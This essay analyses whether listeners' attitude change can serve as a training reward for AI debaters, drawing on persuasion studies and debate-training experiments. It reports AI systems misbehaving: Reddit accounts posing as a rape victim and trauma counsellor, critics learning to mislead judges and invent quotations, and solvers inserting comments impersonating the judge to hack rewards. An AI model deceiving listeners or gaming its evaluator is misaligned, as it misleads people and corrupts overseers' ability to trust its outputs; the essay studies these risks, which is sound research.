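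Some of the accounts also claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The summary doesn't give separate results for these comments, so part of AI's success may have come from invented experience. Linch thinks the lying makes the test more realistic, since real manipulators would lie too. That is reasonable for estimating the danger, but the false identities make the experiment a poor measure of how well AI argues.

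The researchers had not asked the forum's users or moderators for consent. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to block publication. The university's ethics commission had formally warned the lead researcher, but it replied that it couldn't block the paper and that the risks were too small to justify suppressing it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, "of their own accord" according to a university spokesman quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Other researchers can't check the analysis without a full paper.

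### What fading means for who won

A survey taken right after a debate measures only the immediate effect on the listener's opinion. Suppose someone rates their support for a policy at 40 out of 100 and then hears AI argue for it. If their opinion followed the averages in the expert study, their rating would rise to 53 immediately afterwards and fall to 42 ten months later. An experiment that ended with the first survey would count them as a supporter and miss their return to opposing the policy.

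As effects fade, the difference between two persuaders can also shrink. In the expert study, AI's lead over humans fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. An immediate lead may therefore be a poor measure of how much more influence one debater has in the long run.

A shift in opinion can fade even if the argument behind it was sound, because people forget reasons and, over ten months, may hear good ones from the other side. A false claim that nobody corrects could influence people for longer. Waiting before measuring opinion therefore gives a better estimate of a debater's influence but doesn't show which side was right.

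## Human attitude change as a reward for training debaters

Training an AI debater requires a score for every debate. Listeners can supply that score for propositions that have no answer key, such as whether students should wear uniforms. A developer could reward a debater whenever listeners agree with its side more after the debate than before. Researchers have used attitude change to build one-sided persuaders, but not to train two debaters against each other in front of human listeners.

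### From two ratings to a training signal

For a debater who supports the proposition, the reward is:

*reward = agreement after the debate − agreement before it*

A debater's reward is the change in a listener's agreement with its position. If agreement rises from 40 to 52, the debater receives 12 and its opponent receives −12, so the game is zero-sum, as in the original debate proposal. If the reward were only the final rating, a debater would receive the most from listeners who already agreed with it.

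A listener gives one number for a whole conversation, whereas training has to change how likely a model is to write particular words. Developers can bridge that gap in several ways:

- In imitation, they collect the conversations that moved people most and train the model to write similar ones.
- They can train a reward model to predict attitude change from the text, then use its predictions to choose among a persuader's draft replies or as the reward in reinforcement learning.
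- In preference training, they take two arguments for the same claim and count the one that moved its reader further as the winner. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the winner and less likely to write text like the loser.

When the reward is a single listener's change in rating, there is no control group whose change can be subtracted. Someone who starts at 5 out of 100 will probably give a higher rating the second time whatever they hear, and the debater is rewarded for that increase. This matters less when a reward model compares several drafts for the same listener, because the listener's starting point affects every draft's reward equally.

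### Selection and imitation in the British study

Hackenburg and colleagues tested both imitation and a reward model. For the reward model, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had argued for political positions, to predict at each turn how far the listener's belief would change. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies per turn in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the reply that the reward model scored highest. This procedure did not change the persuader itself.

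For imitation, the researchers trained models on about 9,000 highly persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. They applied the two methods, separately and together, to a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| Imitating persuasive dialogues | +0.26 pp (not significant) | +4.89 pp |

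There was no sign that combining the two methods made either work better. Imitation improved accuracy, possibly because many of the dialogues came from GPT-4o, whose claims the open models could copy.

Selection raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With models that already had their developers' own training, such as GPT-4.5, selection added an average of only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A rough formula shows why that would matter. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, choosing the best of 12 at a given turn should gain about:

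*1.63 × r × σ*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true persuasiveness, and r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and that true persuasiveness. Drafts that vary half as much give half the gain. The best of 12 random draws lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 only 1.87, so extra drafts help little.

The 2.32-point gain may understate what the method can do. Every draft in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not select a story over a list of facts, for example. It could also select only from replies that the persuader would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning repeatedly shifts a model towards whatever scores well, so the trained model can produce replies that the original would almost never write. The small loss of accuracy from selection is therefore a poor guide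 to the loss from full training.

### Preference training on shifts in opinion

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere and colleagues, October 2026) tested preference training on 835 Americans. The researchers trained the small version of Llama 3.1 to imitate persuasive arguments, then trained a copy of that model further on preference pairs. The arguments came from an Anthropic collection that includes readers' ratings before and after reading each argument. Each pair contained two arguments about the same claim whose effects on the ratings differed by more than 2 points.

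Each participant read personalized texts from one version of the model, or from a comparison condition, on ten issues such as whether the United States should expand the Supreme Court. Participants had to spend at least 45 seconds on each text. Imitation training raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 points on the study's agreement scale. After preference training it was 0.185, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.81).

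Preference training may still help despite this result. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.05 points, so the true benefit could be almost 0.06, or most of the 0.075 points that imitation had added. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the two versions were equivalent. They also took the preference pairs from the collection they had used for imitation, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them. The study was not preregistered, and it used fixed texts rather than conversations.

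Another result raises doubts about how well the experiment could detect persuasion. Persuasive, personalized texts by GPT-4 moved readers by 0.055 points, about as much as neutral texts did (0.056). In the British study, by contrast, a single message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by several points on a 100-point scale.

Imitation helped in the American experiment but not in the British one. The British models already had instructions to persuade and prior training in conversation, so imitation may have had less to add. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of new conversations, while the preference training reused old data. The results are compatible with attitude change being a usable reward that needs a lot of data.

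### Noise and the price of a label

It needs so much data because one person's attitude change says very little about an argument. Suppose one text is more persuasive than another by 0.30 standard deviations, which is the benefit that Dalmiere and colleagues found for imitation. If one reader rates each text and the scores follow bell curves, the chance that the better text gets the higher score is:

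*Φ(0.30 ÷ √2) ≈ 58%*

Assuming a normal distribution, a preference pair built from two such readers would have the wrong winner 42 per cent of the time. In practice the error rate would be higher, because this study's standard deviation comes from averages over ten issues, and ratings of a single issue vary more.

More readers reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations takes about 175 readers per text, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,600. A reward model doesn't need that many ratings for every text because it learns from patterns that recur across many conversations. However, it must still estimate which of a persuader's seven or so replies contributed to the final rating.

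Human ratings are also expensive. Liu and colleagues, who tested rhetorical tricks in debates about detective puzzles, paid judges $4.50 for a 15-minute task, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. At $4.50 each, a set of 56,283 ratings would cost about $253,000. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment paid about $3 for a model to judge some 50,000 possible debates on a single question. One human judgment at the detective study's $4.50 rate costs as much as about 75,000 of the model's verdicts.

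### Training on simulated listeners

Simulated listeners are tempting replacements for people because they cost less. They also let researchers test several versions of a reply on the same listener from the same starting point. A person who has heard one version can't return to their earlier state of mind to hear another.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model against a larger one that played the listener. The reward was the increase in the listener's support for a claim. Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations to check whether the listener's changes of position were plausible, and found them broadly reasonable. Cheng and You did not measure whether the trained persuader could change the reviewers' own minds. They also cite earlier research in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched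 human judgments poorly.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. The listener is a language model with a hidden psychological profile, such as that of someone who resists pressure whatever the argument. After each reply, software copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions. The persuader receives half of any increase in this score as a reward, and a larger reward at the end if the listener accepts the proposal.

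The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version trained without the belief score. Its skill carried over to other listeners, but those were also models. The researchers had also written the rules for how a listener should react. For example, a listener became permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader had used more than twice without progress. A persuader may learn to vary its approach because of this rule, whether or not people react the same way.

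One of the three questions is whether the persuader is persuasive, and the experiment by Eder and colleagues showed that people's answers to such questions can be a poor guide to how much their opinions change. These persuaders have not been tested on people, so the results show only that a model can learn to persuade other models.

### When false claims pay

Even a reward model that predicted human reactions perfectly could favour false claims. In the British study, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims added anything beyond that. Assume that a false claim is worth the same 0.30 points as a true one. Suppose a debater has drafted a long reply with 12 claims, four of them false, and a short reply with five claims, all true. The predicted effects are:

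*long reply: 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 pp*

*short reply: 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 pp*

The reward model would score the long reply 2.1 points higher. These numbers are illustrative. The slope is a correlation between averages, so adding a claim to a particular reply may not shift anyone's attitude by 0.30 points. The study also did not establish that false claims persuade as well as true ones.

A developer could subtract a penalty *k* for each false claim. The short reply wins once:

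*3.6 − 4k < 1.5, so k > 2.1 ÷ 4 = 0.525 pp*

The penalty has to exceed the 0.30 points that a false claim earns because the long reply also contains three more true claims than the short one. If the debater could also send the long reply without its false claims, that draft would score 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 points and beat both other replies at any penalty above 0.30. The penalty needed therefore depends on which other replies the model can write.

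The calculation assumes a perfect fact-checker. If the checker caught only half of the false claims, the penalty for each one it caught would have to exceed 1.05 points for the short reply to win. If the checker wrongly flagged true claims, a debater could gain by leaving out accurate but unusual facts.

### Whether the reward would train judge hacking

The main objection to rewarding attitude change is that it would train debaters to exploit listeners' errors. This objection rests on the premise that training strengthens whatever earns the reward, even if the developer asked for something else. Kenton and colleagues found good evidence for this in their mathematics runs. They told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions and that misleading the judge would be a failure, but they rewarded it more when the judge rejected the solution. By late in training it rarely admitted that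 a solution was right, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. In runs without a critic, the model that solved the problems learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments.

The argument also assumes that people change their minds for reasons unrelated to correctness. The conspiracy experiments support this, since GPT-4o moved people about as far towards false theories as away from them when it was free to invent evidence. The detective debates also support it, but less strongly than their average shift of 8.6 points might suggest. Liu and colleagues estimated shifts of 7.1 to 11.1 points for four devices, including jargon and padding, but none was significant by itself. They first tested the rewritten debates on six models and kept only the debates that shifted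 at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The result therefore overstates how well typical padding works. It is more relevant to training, which would also keep the tricks that succeed.

However, some of what changes people's minds is also useful to them. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. If being well informed is the easiest way to persuade, rewarding attitude change could make debaters better informed. The objection therefore holds only if exploiting listeners is easier to learn than being right.

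Kenton and colleagues offer some support for this in mathematics. A model rewarded by a judge's votes did almost as well on new problems as on its training problems, while the gap was much larger when the reward came from correct answers. They infer that learning to convince or hack a judge carries over to new problems more easily, perhaps because a model can exploit the same weakness in a judge every time but must work out the mathematics of each problem separately.

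The premise is even more plausible for contested propositions. The model in the mathematics runs could choose its answer, so solving the problem was one way to win. A debater assigned to oppose school uniforms can't switch sides if the evidence favours uniforms, so it can increase its reward only by making its assigned case more convincing.

Finally, the objection assumes that nobody would notice the hacking in time to stop it. When one side is known to be right, the judge's accuracy is that side's win rate, so a developer can halt training when it starts to fall. An average shift in attitudes toward school uniforms doesn't measure accuracy. The assumption is still only partly true, because a developer could count false claims or look for fake quotations, but it holds for appeals to values. If a true story about a bullied child leads a listener to care more about equality, there may be no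 error to find.

The premises make some judge hacking likely if immediate attitude change is the only reward, but they do not show how much to expect. Choosing among 12 drafts lowered accuracy by 2.22 points, which suggests that mild pressure does limited damage, but nobody has measured the effect of stronger pressure with human listeners.

### Adding an opponent

The most obvious remedy is to let another debater expose the tricks. In the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and then held up, whereas without one it peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. They also cite a concurrent experiment in which training by debate improved the solutions, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

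Arcadia Alignment tested the effect of adding an opponent when, as in the British study, a judge's score is used to choose which draft to keep. On ten programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the share that the judge accepted but lowered the share that worked. Adding a critic removed this effect. Debate also did better than giving the solver more room to think, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made no clear difference, which suggests that a critic without this selection provides most of the protection, at least at this level of selection pressure.

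The detective debates, sometimes read as evidence that an opponent isn't enough to counter persuasive tricks, gave the opponent no chance to respond to them. Liu and colleagues added fallacies to one side's speeches after both sides had finished writing, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. A debater able to respond might have reduced the 8.6-point shift.

Opponents can also introduce new errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. On a contested proposition, both debaters would have an incentive to do the same, and the reward would depend only on which of them changed the listener's attitude more.

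### Penalties, delays and word limits

No study has trained a persuader with a penalty for false claims. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. The mathematics runs suggest that a model might learn to ignore such an instruction during training if doing so increased its reward, so the penalty would have to be part of the reward. The automated checker in the British study agreed closely enough with professional fact-checkers to make this practical. A debater might still learn which falsehoods the checker misses, or mislead people with carefully chosen true facts.

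Measuring opinion a month later would stop rewarding shifts that vanish within days. In the British study, about 40 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the ratings were just as noisy the second time, detecting the smaller effect would take about six times as many people:

*1 ÷ 0.4² ≈ 6*

Some listeners would also drop out, and the developer would have to wait a month for each round of training. A false claim that nobody corrected could still cause a lasting change, so the delay would remove only some of the reward for hacking.

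There is better evidence for equal word limits. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words for the critic and deducted more from its reward the further it went over. Training was stable at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. A limit prevents one way of exploiting the judge but may encourage others. It also restricts useful information, and the researchers warn that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error.

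### Informed judges and panels

A judge who knows more should be harder to exploit. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, the solver learned to hack it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic offset most of this effect. There is similar evidence from experiments with people, since confident participants in the study by Jones and colleagues resisted false claims better than true ones. But a developer who selected informed listeners for a debate on immigration would have to decide what counts as informed. A test of factual knowledge might be fair, but the people who passed it could also have different values from everyone else.

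Using more judges reduces random noise, but it does not remove errors that the judges share. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is:

*effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates this correlation for panels of copies of one language model. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones, and at 0.70 they are equivalent to about 1.35. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

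Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from increasing their panels of model judges from three to seven. Voting worked better for their human judges, but only where most panel members tended towards the right answer. A developer could recruit listeners with different politics and backgrounds so that their errors partly cancel out. But a larger or more varied panel would do little against a weakness that most people share, such as being impressed by a long list of claims.
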